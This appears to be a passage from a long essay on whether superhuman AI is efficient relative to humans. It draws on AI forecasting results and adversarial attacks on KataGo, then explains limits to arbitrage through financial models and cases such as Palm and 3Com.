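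OpenAI reported in September 2026 that many of the long tasks its agents completed successfully needed human help. This shows that a person could improve on what an agent would have done alone, but not whether the person foresaw the agent's mistake or noticed it only once the agent was in trouble.

### Forecasting and epistemic efficiency

Shops and research projects mostly test an agent's choices, while forecasting tournaments test its estimates. Tournaments have the advantage that every forecast is recorded before the event and the scoring rule makes the goal clear.

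AI forecasters have improved very quickly. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027. Metaculus reported that the professionals were still narrowly ahead in a later tournament with 173 programs and 297 questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolated from older results to estimate that the best AI systems scored about 31 points in July, against 36 for the top humans.

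On September 5th an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins. Stronger evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which found in July that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, explains that parity here means the scores were statistically indistinguishable.

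But parity is a long way from efficiency. Suppose an AI system and a human are equally accurate, measured by the average squared difference between their forecasts and what happens, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If they ever disagree, somebody who averages their forecasts will do better than either:

error of the average = shared error − ¼ × average squared disagreement.

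If the human's and the system's forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the squared disagreement is 0.01, and averaging the forecasts reduces the squared error by 0.0025. So the human knows something that the system's forecasts don't fully reflect, even though her own are no more accurate.

An efficient system would have to be clearly ahead. If her forecast contained nothing useful beyond the system's own, then every departure from the system's number would be noise, and noise adds to her error:

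human's error = system's error + average squared disagreement.

With the same 10-point differences, her error would have to be 0.01 higher than the system's. A tournament may be too small to detect that difference, so a finding of parity neither rules out efficiency nor establishes it. Organisers could test for efficiency directly by checking whether a mixture of human and AI forecasts beats the AI forecasts alone on new questions.

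*Tetlock Among the Machines* lists faults in AI forecasters that suggest humans still have something to add. The systems can't always read web pages that humans can, they sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident in their reasoning, and they miss connections. The lack of access to web pages is easy to fix. Overconfidence is an error in a known direction, so if events to which a system gives a 90% chance happen only 80% of the time, anyone can improve its forecasts by moving them towards 50%. If the system is only occasionally overconfident, an observer has to be able to tell when in order to benefit.

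Humans also do better on conditional questions, such as how a policy would affect the crime rate if a government adopted it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In 2026, experts thought the systems were still behind the best humans on conditional questions. This matters for instrumental efficiency because choosing a strategy means predicting what would happen under each option, so a system could win forecasting tournaments and still be bad at comparing plans.

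The comparison can also be reversed, to ask whether humans leave better options that AI systems can see. Since June, the company FutureSearch has gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI's estimates differ from prices on Kalshi, a prediction market. If the gain lasts, those prices are inefficient relative to FutureSearch's AI. A developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this was the sixth-best return in the market's history, and a result picked from so many traders is partly due to luck.

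### What the failures have in common

The cases differ in how directly they test the claim.

| Case | Is the goal clear? | Does the human have a machine's help? | When can the human name the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess fortresses | Yes | No | In advance |
| Ring attack in Go | Yes | To find it, but not to use it | In advance, once a program has found it |
| Handicap match in Go | Yes | In training, but not in play | Only afterwards |
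| Project Vend | Partly | No | Often in advance |
| Research agents | Fairly | Not for the recorded predictions | Some in advance, most afterwards |
| Forecasting | Yes | Often, since top forecasters use AI | In advance, if a mixture beats the AI |

The clearest failures seem to occur where training did little to correct the mistake. KataGo practised against copies of itself, which had the same blind spot and so never exploited it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because changing the network didn't remove the fault. Until researchers built the adversary, KataGo had no equivalent of the traders who correct a market's errors.

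The shopkeeper and the research agents had a different problem. They often didn't act on correct criticism, even when they agreed with it, whereas the informal argument for efficiency assumes that an agent corrects the errors it knows about. Acting on the reviews more often would have helped them more than having a better reviewer.

Several of these weaknesses have shrunk. The shop went from losses to profits, research agents now handle engineering that experts expected them to fail at, and AI forecasters won a major tournament seven months after Metaculus had ranked them below its professionals. KataGo's weakness with rings has been harder to fix, although no published attack tests a version later than May 2024. Its average play was already far above human level when the first attack succeeded, so further gains in average strength may do little to prevent its worst mistakes.

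KataGo is a counterexample to the idea that superhuman ability in a domain brings efficiency there. It doesn't refute the claim about a superintelligence, because that claim relies on abilities KataGo lacks, such as reading a paper about its own weakness or asking why it keeps losing ring-shaped groups of stones. The attackers also had an unusual advantage, since they could practise against a frozen copy for as long as they liked. A human champion who forgot every game would probably keep losing to the same trick too. An agent that learned from its first defeat would give an attacker far fewer chances.

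This defence has limits. KataGo learned from its attackers in the nine-round experiment, and a new attacker still won 42% of games. A superintelligence might generalise better from such lessons, as a human novice does, but none of these experiments shows that it would. And if we take every failure as proof that the system wasn't a superintelligence, no evidence could count against the claim.

A defender can avoid this by predicting how the failures will change as systems improve. People should need more computing power to find an exploitable mistake, and the mistake should last for less time after they find it. In forecasting, the best mixture of human and AI forecasts should give the human forecaster less weight as systems improve. When the two are equally accurate, it gives her half the weight. If the systems become efficient relative to her, it will give her none, even on questions she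 picked because she thought the system would get them wrong.

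## Why can a known mispricing survive?

An option that looks better than the one somebody chose may be worse once we count what it takes to carry out. Economists have studied this problem most closely in financial markets, where a price can stay wrong for months even though professional traders know it is wrong. The costs, risks and constraints that stop informed traders from correcting a mispricing are called limits to arbitrage.

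According to *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010), a mispricing usually lasts because somebody's demand pushes the price away from the asset's value and something keeps arbitrageurs from pushing it back. The demand need not be foolish. For example, a fund that tracks a share index has to buy a share that joins the index, whatever the price.

### Research has to pay

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that a market cannot be perfectly efficient if information costs money. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody would profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and prices could not reflect what it would have found. A market therefore settles at what they call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough to pay the people who correct them.

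Suppose that studying a company costs $10,000 a year, and that the errors in its share price are worth $120,000 a year, shared equally among the analysts who study it. Twelve analysts can cover their costs. A thirteenth would reduce each share to about $9,200, which is less than the research costs, so someone would quit. If most of them quit, the rest would make large profits, which would attract new rivals.

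Analysts can recover the cost of their research only if the price doesn't reveal everything they learn. If only good news could raise the price, everyone else could infer the analysts' conclusions from it without paying. In practice, an outsider who sees the price rise can't tell whether an analyst has found good news or someone has invested an inheritance. The argument therefore depends on noise traders, whose demand doesn't follow the asset's value and can push the price further from it.

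Grossman and Stiglitz's argument explains why some errors remain undiscovered, but not why a known error lasts. An analyst who has discovered that a $100 share is worth $110 can't recover what she spent on research, so she should ignore that cost and keep buying until the price reaches $110. If she stops earlier, it must be for a reason other than the cost of research.

### A wrong price can get worse

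One reason is noise-trader risk, the danger that noise traders will push a wrong price further from the asset's value before it recovers. The best-known model of this risk, by J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann (1990), has two assets that pay the same income forever. The price of one never changes, while noise traders move the price of the other.

Suppose both assets pay $5 a year. The stable one costs $100, and the other has fallen to $90. An arbitrageur sells the stable one short and buys the other, which leaves her with $10. The $5 she receives each year covers the $5 she owes, so if she can hold both positions forever, she keeps the $10 whatever the noise traders do. But suppose she has to close the trade in a year, and by then the noise traders have become gloomier and pushed the price down to $80. She pays $100 to buy back the stable asset and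 sells the other for $80. Closing the trade costs her $20, and she made $10 opening it, so she loses $10 overall.

This risk can be self-fulfilling. Arbitrageurs who expect the price to swing trade cautiously, which lets noise traders move the price. If arbitrageurs expected no swings, they would trade freely and there would be none.

The result depends on arbitrageurs having short horizons and the market having no final date. If both assets paid back $100 on a known day, nobody would face resale risk in the last year, so arbitrageurs would correct the price at the start of that year. This would make the year before safe too, and so on back to the present. Gromb and Vayanos describe a 2006 critique by Loewenstein and Willard, who found that the gap disappears if the model lets interest rates adjust, rules out negative prices or limits borrowing. Gromb and Vayanos accept that the model's most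 striking result may not be robust, but they still regard the risk of having to sell at a bad time as a real obstacle to arbitrage.

### Trading with other people's money

The model assumes that arbitrageurs have short horizons. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains what causes them. In one of its examples, a contract for the future delivery of German government bonds costs 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will gain 5,000 marks when the prices meet, but she first has to deposit 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to 250,000, she immediately owes another 5,000. If she can't find the money, she has to close the trade at a loss, even if the contracts are identical and the prices are certain to meet.

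People who are good at spotting such gaps seldom have enough money of their own. They mostly invest for clients who know much less about the market, and Shleifer and Vishny built a model with three dates to show what follows from this. In the model, an asset is worth V = 1, which we can take to mean $1 million for the whole issue. Everyone will recognise this value on the third date. Until then, noise traders are too pessimistic and spend only V − S on the asset, where S measures their pessimism. Arbitrageurs know the true value and spend D. Together the two groups buy the whole issue, so its price is

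p = V − S + D.

On the first date, S is 0.3. The arbitrageurs have funds of F₁ = 0.2 and spend all of it, so the price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9. On the second date, the noise traders may come to their senses, in which case the price goes to 1. But they may also become more pessimistic, with S rising to 0.4. The arbitrageurs then lose money, and their clients react to the loss. The arbitrageurs' funds on the second date are

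F₂ = F₁ + a × (gain or loss on the trade),

with a = 1.2. For every dollar that the arbitrageurs lose, their funds shrink by $1.20, because clients withdraw another 20 cents. The second price depends on how much money the arbitrageurs have left, and that depends on the second price, so we have to solve two equations together:

p₂ = 1 − 0.4 + F₂

F₂ = 0.2 + 1.2 × 0.2 × (p₂/0.9 − 1).

The solution is p₂ = 0.7636 and F₂ = 0.1636.

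| | First date | Second date, if pessimism deepens |
|---|---|---|
| Noise traders' pessimism | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Arbitrageurs' funds | 0.2 | 0.1636 |
| Price | 0.9 | 0.7636 |
| Part of the issue that arbitrageurs own | 22.2% | 21.4% |
| Gain from holding until the third date | 11% | 31% |

On the second date the arbitrageurs know that the asset offers a certain gain of 31%, but they have to sell some of their holdings because all their money is in the asset and clients want some of it back. If clients had withdrawn nothing (a = 1), the arbitrageurs would have kept their 22.2% of the asset and the price would have been 0.7714. If clients had replaced the losses, the price would have been 0.8. With unlimited funds, arbitrageurs would have kept the price at 1 throughout.

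The forced sales also magnify the shock. Pessimism deepens by 0.1, but the price falls by 0.136.

Arbitrageurs can prepare for this by keeping some cash. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, they do so if the chance of deeper pessimism is above 35%. At 50%, they spend only 0.1743 on the first date, so the price starts at 0.8743 instead of 0.9. If pessimism then deepens, they can buy more, and the price falls only to 0.7766. The risk of a larger mispricing later therefore increases the initial mispricing, even if pessimism never deepens.

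Shleifer and Vishny accept that clients who chase past returns can sometimes help correct a mispricing. If a price recovers in stages, an early gain brings arbitrageurs new money, which speeds up the rest of the recovery. Their firmest result concerns extreme cases, in which arbitrageurs have already invested all their money when the mispricing gets worse. They also accept that arbitrageurs make money on average and usually move prices towards fundamental value.

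### Why clients judge by past returns

The clients in this model are rational. They can't observe the mispricing, so they have to guess whether their manager lost money through bad luck or lack of skill. Suppose half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers lose heavily in one year out of five, because mispricings sometimes widen, while unskilled managers lose heavily in three years out of five. A client whose manager has just lost heavily should lower his estimate of the chance that she is skilled from 50% to 25%. He is right to move his money to a manager he knows nothing about, even though the skilled managers who have just lost money may have their best opportunities ever.

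If an investor knew that all managers were equally skilled, a loss would be either chance or a sign that the bargain had become better. He would have no reason to withdraw his money and might add more.

Explaining the trade to her investor would give away the manager's method, and it might not convince him, because he couldn't easily check the explanation and an unskilled manager would offer a similar one. She could promise to cover any further losses herself, but she may have too little money left to keep the promise. Contracts that pay managers only for success don't solve the problem either, because an unskilled manager has less to gain from other work and so might accept such a contract and hope to be lucky.

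A fund could also forbid withdrawals for several years, but Shleifer and Vishny reply that such rules are uncommon because they can leave clients stuck with a bad manager. Lenders may demand money even sooner than clients do, since they usually require repayment once the collateral is worth little more than the loan. A cautious manager may sell before anyone asks for money, because she fears what another loss would do to her fund.

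### How risk and costs enter the price

Gromb and Vayanos combine several of these limits in one equation. Outside investors want to buy u shares of asset A for reasons unrelated to its value. Arbitrageurs sell them the shares short and hedge by buying a similar asset, B, which is correctly priced. Let A's payoff have mean d̄ and standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the payoffs of A and B, α the arbitrageurs' risk aversion, and c the cost of selling one share short.

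An arbitrageur who sells x shares short expects to gain p − d̄ − c on each. Hedging with B removes a fraction ρ² of the variance, so she is left with σ²(1 − ρ²) per share. She chooses x to maximise her expected gain minus a penalty for risk,

x(p − d̄ − c) − ½αx²σ²(1 − ρ²).

The best x is the one at which p − d̄ − c = ασ²(1 − ρ²)x. Since the arbitrageurs have to supply all the shares that outsiders want, x must equal u, and the price is

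p = d̄ + ασ²(1 − ρ²)u + c.

If outsiders want to sell instead, u is negative and the arbitrageurs buy. They don't need to borrow any shares, so c drops out.

Suppose A pays $100 on average with a standard deviation of $10, its correlation with B is 0.9, outsiders want 200 shares, α is 0.001, and selling a share short costs $1. The price is then $104.80. Of the $4.80 gap, $1 covers the cost of selling short and $3.80 compensates the arbitrageurs for the risk they can't hedge. The price would be $121 if they had nothing to hedge with and $101 if they could hedge perfectly.

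Risk-neutral traders care only about the average result, so their α is zero. The risk term is then also zero, however poor the hedge, and the price is again $101.

A trader who can wait for the payoff avoids noise-trader risk, which enters the model when we add an earlier trading date. A trader who buys or sells on that date but has to close her position before the payoff doesn't know how many shares outsiders will want when she closes it. If that number has a standard deviation of 400, the variance she can't hedge rises from 19 to about 77, and the increase comes entirely from other people's trading.

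So for a patient, risk-neutral trader, only the term c remains, and waiting can increase it. If the owner of the shares charges $1 a month to lend them, the short seller pays $12 when the gap takes a year to close.

A trader with no rivals may leave part of a price gap open, even if she is patient, risk-neutral and has unlimited money. Suppose two identical assets differ in price by $12, and the gap narrows by $2 for every thousand shares that she buys of one and sells of the other. She profits most by trading 3,000 shares of each, which earns her $6 a share, or $18,000. If she traded 6,000, the gap would close and she would make nothing. Kondo and Papanikolaou obtain this result in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, using a model with a single round of trading. They note that with many rounds she would keep trading until the gap closed.

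### Limits on borrowing

Arbitrageurs can face a limit even when their hedge is perfect. Suppose A and B will pay the same amount, between $80 and $120. Arbitrageurs who sell short 200 shares of A and buy 200 of B can't lose if they hold both to the end. But in Gromb and Vayanos's version of this case, they have to put up collateral for each asset separately. Whoever lends them shares of A wants protection in case A pays $120, and whoever lends them money to buy B wants protection in case B pays $80. When both assets cost $100, the arbitrageurs need $20 of their own for each of the 400 shares, or $8,000 in all. If they have less, A's price has to rise above B's.

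Lenders demand more security for volatile assets, so arbitrageurs are least able to correct mispricings in turbulent markets. When a price falls, investors who bought with borrowed money lose wealth, their lenders demand more security, and the investors have to sell, which lowers the price further. These forced sales resemble those in Shleifer and Vishny's model, but they can happen without any client losing faith in a manager. Franzoni (2026) explains in *Limits of Arbitrage* that price falls can also spread to unrelated assets, because traders who need cash may sell whatever they can sell most easily.

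Competition among arbitrageurs helps keep the remaining price gaps risky. Péter Kondor showed in 2009 that a gap can't stay open if everyone knows it will never widen, because arbitrageurs would trade on it at once and narrow it until it could widen again. Traders who keep some cash in case a gap widens may therefore be acting sensibly, even though they appear to be ignoring a bargain.

### Waiting for the others

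A trader who can't correct a price on her own also depends on when other traders will act. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier called this synchronization risk. In Franzoni's account of their work, arbitrageurs learn about a mispricing at different times, none has enough money to remove it alone, and each must pay to keep a position open.

Suppose a share worth $100 trades at $130, and the price will fall to $100 only when five funds are selling it short. Borrowing the share costs $2 a month. A fund that sells short today will gain $10 a share if the price falls in ten months, but will lose $10 if it falls in twenty. The fund knows the price is wrong but not how many of the others know it too, so it may well wait. If all five funds wait for each other, the mispricing lasts longer.

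A fund may do better by buying the overpriced share. If the price is rising by $3 a month, the fund can buy at $130 and hope to sell before the others start selling. Abreu and Brunnermeier showed in 2003 that buying in this situation can be rational. The well-informed traders expected to correct the price then push it further from the share's value for a while.

### Ideas that others can steal

Most models of limited arbitrage assume that nobody has both the understanding and the money to correct a mispricing. Makarov and Plantin (2012), in *Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage*, doubt this because the financial industry has grown enormously and attracted many highly skilled people. But raising more money may not help a trader if she has to reveal her idea to get it, because she can't patent the idea and others could copy it.

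In Kondo and Papanikolaou's model, a trader discovers that two assets with different prices will pay the same amount. She can trade only 1,000 shares of each on her own. A bank could give her as much money as she wants, but once she explains the idea, the bank has the expertise to use it without her. No court could later establish who told whom what. Only its reputation restrains the bank, because traders will take their future ideas elsewhere if it steals this one.

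The following figures apply their formulas to two price gaps, again assuming that each gap narrows by $2 for every thousand shares traded of each asset.

| | $12 gap | $24 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's profit if she keeps the idea secret | $10,000 | $22,000 |
| Joint profit if the bank funds her honestly | $18,000 | $72,000 |
| Most the bank can take without leaving her worse off | $8,000 | $50,000 |
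| Bank's profit if it steals the idea | $12,500 | $60,500 |
| What the bank gains by stealing | $4,500 | $10,500 |

If the bank expects to earn $6,000 from future business with traders, it will be honest about the $12 gap but not about the $24 gap. The trader therefore shares the smaller idea, and the bank's money cuts that gap to $6. She keeps the bigger idea secret, and her 1,000 shares reduce that gap only to $22. The bank's temptation to cheat grows with the value of the idea it is shown, while the value of its reputation depends on the average idea, so the best opportunities are the ones that don't get enough money.

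Making the trader richer can leave a larger mispricing. If she could trade 2,000 shares of each asset on her own, she would have more to lose from theft and would demand a larger part of the profit. Even if the bank's reputation were still worth $6,000, the largest gap she would reveal would fall from $15 to $12. Before, she would have revealed a $14 gap, and the bank's money would have reduced it to $7. Now she would keep it secret and reduce it only to $10. More competition between banks has a similar effect, because a bank that earns less from each trader has less to lose by cheating her.

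Makarov and Plantin consider traders who together have enough money to use every opportunity, although each can hold only one trade at a time. A trader who finds two opportunities could sell one to a colleague, but he would have to explain it, and the colleague could then use the same method to find others. Suppose two opportunities exist at any time, and each takes as long to find as to pay off. If both times are short, the trader's expected long-run profits are about 11% lower when he shares the method with one colleague than when he keeps it to himself, even though working alone leaves some opportunities unused.

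They predict that secrecy is most likely for trades that take a moderate time to pay off. If trades pay off very quickly, new ones keep appearing and a rival does little harm. If they pay off very slowly, any harm from a rival is far in the future. A trader whose idea works only once has no method to protect, so he can take his position and then tell everyone about it.

Traders sometimes share their ideas. *Information Exchange and the Limits of Arbitrage* predicts that they share more when they are short of money and noise traders strongly influence prices. Sharing makes prices more accurate, but it also leads many traders to hold the same positions, so they can all lose money at once.

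### Are the limits overstated?

A critic can reply that traders who know about these dangers will prepare for them. *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage*, by Hombert and Thesmar, models arbitrageurs who choose their financing before they enter the market. Some choose funding that they can keep in bad times, so they can buy when the others have to sell. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, a group of such traders with another 0.24 to spend on the second date would have raised the price to 1.

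Traders may not even need much money to correct a mispricing. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage* reports that some arbitrageurs with little capital spend heavily on research into overvalued companies and then profit by credibly revealing what they know. A trader who has sold $100,000 of a company's shares short is too small to move the price by trading. But if she publishes photographs of the company's empty factory, its shareholders will sell and the price will fall. Since other traders learn the news from her, she doesn't have to guess when they will find out or hold her position for long.

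Shleifer and Vishny anticipated part of this objection. They agree that traders with secure funding could undo the forced sales, but expect most of them to have spent their money by the time a mispricing becomes extreme. Outsiders with money usually lack the experience to trade in a specialised market and the reputation to raise other people's money for it. Publicity works when others can check the evidence quickly and will act on it. Shareholders may sell after seeing a photograph of an empty factory, but not after reading an argument that a sound company is 20% too expensive. In 2000, anyone could calculate from published prices that shares in the computer maker Palm were too expensive compared with those of its parent, 3Com, and the mispricing still lasted about two months.

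As the critics say, the models don't show that mispricings are common or large. Shleifer and Vishny assume that the price returns to 1 on the third date, and the size of the fall depends on numbers they chose. They also expect a mispricing to shrink once enough investors understand it, though they think this takes a long time when the profits are irregular and slow to arrive. The theory is most convincing for sudden, severe mispricings in specialised markets and for assets that are expensive to sell short.

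### Hidden gains and gains not worth taking

Some of these frictions keep traders from noticing a gain, while others make it not worth taking. Suppose a share is $10 too expensive, borrowing it costs $4, and a trader wants $6 for taking the risk. Her net gain would be zero, so she loses nothing by leaving the mispricing alone. If her net gain would have been $5 but she never noticed the mispricing, she has missed out on that $5.

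We can usually tell the two kinds apart by asking what would happen if everyone concerned learned about the mispricing and could verify it.

| Friction | What would change if everyone knew? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | Traders would act at once | Hidden gain |
| Ideas that others can steal | Banks would trade on the idea | Gain hidden from those with money |
| Withdrawals after a loss | Clients would leave their money in | Gain hidden from clients |
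| Synchronization risk | Traders would act together | Visible gain, but its timing is hidden |
| Limits on borrowing | Lenders might ask for less security | Partly hidden from lenders |
| Risk that traders can't hedge | Nothing | Visible, not worth taking |
| Noise-trader risk | Nothing, if noise traders ignore the news | Visible, not worth taking for a trader who can't wait |
| Cost of selling short | Nothing | Visible, not worth taking |

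In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the arbitrageurs know that the asset is a bargain at 0.7636, even though an onlooker who sees them sell at that price might conclude that they don't. They sell because their clients withdraw money. The clients don't know the asset is a bargain, and withdrawing isn't a mistake given what they do know. An onlooker who knows the asset's value and has money that nobody can take back before the third date can buy the asset and make the 31% gain.

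## How much do traders leave untaken, and what stops them?

Models of limited arbitrage show that a known mispricing can last, but not how often this happens or how much money traders leave behind. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of assets whose values have a fixed relation, because one can tell that one of the two is mispriced without a theory of the right price. The handheld-computer maker Palm and its parent company, 3Com, were such a pair.

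### Palm and 3Com

On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm's shares to the public. It said it would give the other 95% to its own shareholders before the end of the year, about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so the Palm shares that came with one 3Com share were worth about $145, but a 3Com share closed at $81.81. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, calculate that these prices implied a value of −$63 a share, or −$22 billion in all, for the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

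A trader could in principle borrow 1.525 Palm shares, sell them for $145, buy one 3Com share for $82, and keep the $63 difference. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares to its shareholders, she would return the ones she received to the lender and still own what was left of 3Com. The main risk was that 3Com would cancel the distribution, for example if the tax authorities refused to treat it as tax-free. Newspapers explained the mispricing the next day, yet it lasted 47 trading days.

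The shares were hard to borrow. Many of the brokers and institutions that controlled them had agreed not to lend any straight after the offering. Later, a short seller might pay as much as 35% a year to borrow them. Franzoni instead gives a "rebate" of −30%, which means that the short seller got no interest on the proceeds of her sale and paid 30% on top. Ordinary interest rates were a little above 6% that spring, so the lost interest and the 30% together roughly match the 35% figure.

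Even a fee of 35% is too small to explain the gap. Borrowing $145 worth of Palm shares at that rate until the distribution in late July would have cost about $20, leaving more than $40 of the $63. For many traders, the obstacle must have been that they couldn't find shares to borrow, or that the lender might demand them back early.

Option prices show how much traders would have given up to avoid borrowing shares. On 17 March, Palm traded at $55.25. By buying a put option (a right to sell) and selling a call option (a right to buy), a trader could fix a sale at $55 in November and borrow against that money immediately. After paying for the options, she would have had $39.12, 29% less than she would have got by selling a borrowed share. The same trade with options that expired in May would have cost her 14%. These costs are about 47% a year over the eight months to November and 119% a year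 over the two months to May. (Lamont and Thaler print 147% for the longer period, which seems to be a slip.) Measured by option prices, the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share instead of −$16.26, so a trader who had to use options could not make a sure profit.

In a few weeks, even the options left a gain. Lamont himself made money trading on such gains. He and Thaler suspect that a few million dollars' worth of orders would have removed them, and are puzzled that other arbitrageurs didn't place those orders.

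People who already owned Palm could have made a much larger gain without borrowing anything. Someone with 1,525 Palm shares could have sold them for about $145,000 at the first day's closing price, bought 1,000 3Com shares for about $82,000, and kept the remaining $63,000. If the distribution went ahead, she would have got her 1,525 Palm shares back later. Yet at the peak, investors held $2.5 billion worth of Palm shares. Some of them probably didn't know about the alternative. Others may have hoped to resell at a higher price before 3Com distributed its Palm shares. Trading volumes suggest that the average owner kept the shares for only about ten trading days.

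The supply of shares to borrow grew slowly. Short sellers had sold 19% of Palm's publicly traded shares by the middle of March, 45% a month later, and 148% by the peak in July. The total could exceed 100% because someone who bought a borrowed share could lend it out again. As short selling increased, the gap closed.

Palm wasn't unique. Lamont and Thaler found 18 cases between 1996 and 2000 in which a parent sold a small part of a subsidiary and promised to distribute the remaining shares. In six of them, all technology companies, prices clearly implied a negative value for the parent's other assets. This test catches only the largest errors, so some of the other twelve may also have been mispriced.

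### Eighty-two similar cases

Mitchell, Pulvino and Stafford (2002), in *Limited Arbitrage in Equity Markets*, used a broader sample of 82 cases between 1985 and 2000 in which a company seemed to be worth less than its stake in another listed company, whether or not it had promised to distribute that stake.

By the end of 2000, 77 of these cases had ended, and in 27 of them (35%) the link between the two companies ended before their prices came into line. A simpler measure, which assumes that the parent's other assets just cover its debts, gives 18 cases out of 66, or 27%. Takeovers ended 14 of those 18, and in the other four the parent's shares were delisted. For example, Cordant Technologies owned most of Howmet and offered in November 1999 to buy the rest. Howmet's price jumped, and a trader who had bet on the gap closing lost 25% in a day. Howmet's board later rejected the offer and another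 company bid for Cordant, so a trader who had been able to keep the position open would have made 35% in about four months.

The average trade lasted 236 trading days from the first mispricing to the event that ended it. The median was 92 days, and trades ranged from one day to 2,796 days, or about eleven years. For trades in which the prices converged, the median was roughly 70 days. This uncertainty about timing makes the annual return uncertain too. Mitchell and colleagues show that the same gain is worth 47% a year if it arrives after the median time, 238% if the trade ends as early as the fastest quarter did, and 14% if it takes as long as the slowest quarter.

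A trader can also lose nearly everything on a gap that does close. In December 1998, Creative Computers sold 20% of its online auction business, uBid, and promised to distribute the rest. A trader who bet on the gap five days later could expect to make about 45% in six months. American rules required her to deposit half the value of both the shares she bought and the shares she sold short. She also had to add money, or close part of the trade, whenever losses reduced her deposit too far. The figures in the table are for a trader who closed part of it each time.

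| Date | Implied value of the rest of Creative Computers | Change in her money | What remains of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 1998 | −$28 million | | $1,000 |
| 18 December | −$94 million | −26% | $740 |
| 21 December | −$254 million | −84% | $118 |
| 22 December | −$505 million | −91% | $11 |
| 23 December | −$766 million | −63% | $4 |
| 7 June 1999 | Shares distributed | +150% | $10 |

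Creative Computers kept its promise and the gap closed on schedule, but by then the trader had lost 99% of her money.

This was the worst case, but across the whole sample, a specialist's returns would have been about 50% higher if gaps had closed smoothly. Traders could have deposited enough extra cash that they never had to close a trade early, but their returns would then have been barely higher than the interest on a safe investment.

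Lamont and Thaler blame mainly the difficulty of selling short, while Mitchell and colleagues blame mainly imperfect information. Fewer than a hundred cases had occurred in sixteen years, and the evidence that betting on them paid off was statistically weak. A trader who saw such a gap in 1990 couldn't know whether it was a bargain or a sign of hidden debts. The cost of borrowing shares, on the other hand, was often bearable. A broker's records covered 24 of the recent cases, and short sellers received a negative rebate in only six of them.

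Mitchell and colleagues also found that most of the remaining gap disappeared within three days when a company announced the date of a distribution or a favourable tax ruling, even though no more shares had become available to borrow. Palm's gap closed at this point too. But this evidence fits both explanations, because a short seller who knows the date also knows how long she will have to pay the fee. Hidden debts can't explain the gap in Palm's first weeks, since no debt could make a 3Com share worth less than the Palm shares its owner was about to receive, so the shortage of shares to borrow seems the better explanation there. Uncertainty about the outcome probably mattered more in the older cases, where the parent had promised nothing.

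### Clients who want their money back

In the two years before March 2000, American shares that were expensive relative to their companies' sales, most of them in technology, roughly quadrupled in price. They then collapsed. Unlike the mispricing of Palm and uBid, this one affected a whole class of shares and had no set date for its correction. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel used the quarterly reports that large investors must file to find out what hedge funds did. Hedge funds come closest to the arbitrageurs in the models because they are lightly regulated and can borrow money and sell short.

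Most of the hedge funds bought technology shares, which made up a larger part of their holdings than of the market as a whole until around the peak. The reports leave out short positions, but Brunnermeier and Nagel found no sign that the funds were secretly betting against these shares. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) quotes their conclusion that hedge funds as a whole did nothing to correct prices.

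Two famous funds made opposite choices about technology shares. Julian Robertson, who had built Tiger Management into a $20 billion business, told his investors that he wouldn't touch internet companies, and by June 1999 Tiger held no technology shares. According to Euro2day's *Tiger Cub funds hit in tech-led stock slide*, Tiger's clients had withdrawn billions of dollars by the end of the year. Tiger closed in March 2000, just before the bubble burst and Robertson turned out to be right. George Soros's fund bought technology shares aggressively after June 1999, and clients gave it more money.

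The financial crisis of 2007–2009 provides broader evidence than two funds can. Itzhak Ben-David, Francesco Franzoni and Rabih Moussawi studied the same kind of reports and found that hedge funds reduced their shareholdings by 12% in the selloff quarters of 2007 and by 31% in those of 2008. The funds also closed short positions, so they were selling shares they had thought cheap and buying back shares they had thought expensive, which tends to make a mispricing worse.

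To find out why, the researchers compared each fund's sales with the withdrawals that followed, since clients have to give notice and a manager sells before the money is due. Franzoni reports that these withdrawals account for 43% of the extra selling in those quarters, and withdrawals and borrowing together for 78%. Funds sold mainly volatile shares, for which lenders demand the most security, and shares they could sell without moving the price much. Mutual funds, which borrow little, barely sold at all. The estimate for borrowing is less reliable than the one for withdrawals, because no one had data on how each fund's debts changed over time.

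The same thing happened to convertible bonds, which their owners can exchange for shares. *Slow Moving Capital* (Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino, 2007) describes how specialist funds had to sell these bonds in 1998 and 2005, which pushed prices below their value, sometimes for months.

Fear of withdrawals can affect managers whose clients never withdraw. *Hedge funds, signaling, and optimal lockups* (Linnainmaa and Moreira, 2018) models a skilled manager who can choose a trade that pays well on average but usually loses a little while she waits. She puts less money into the trade because clients judge her by her returns. Clients expect skilled managers to do this, so they treat a bad quarter as stronger evidence against her, which gives her even more reason to avoid one.

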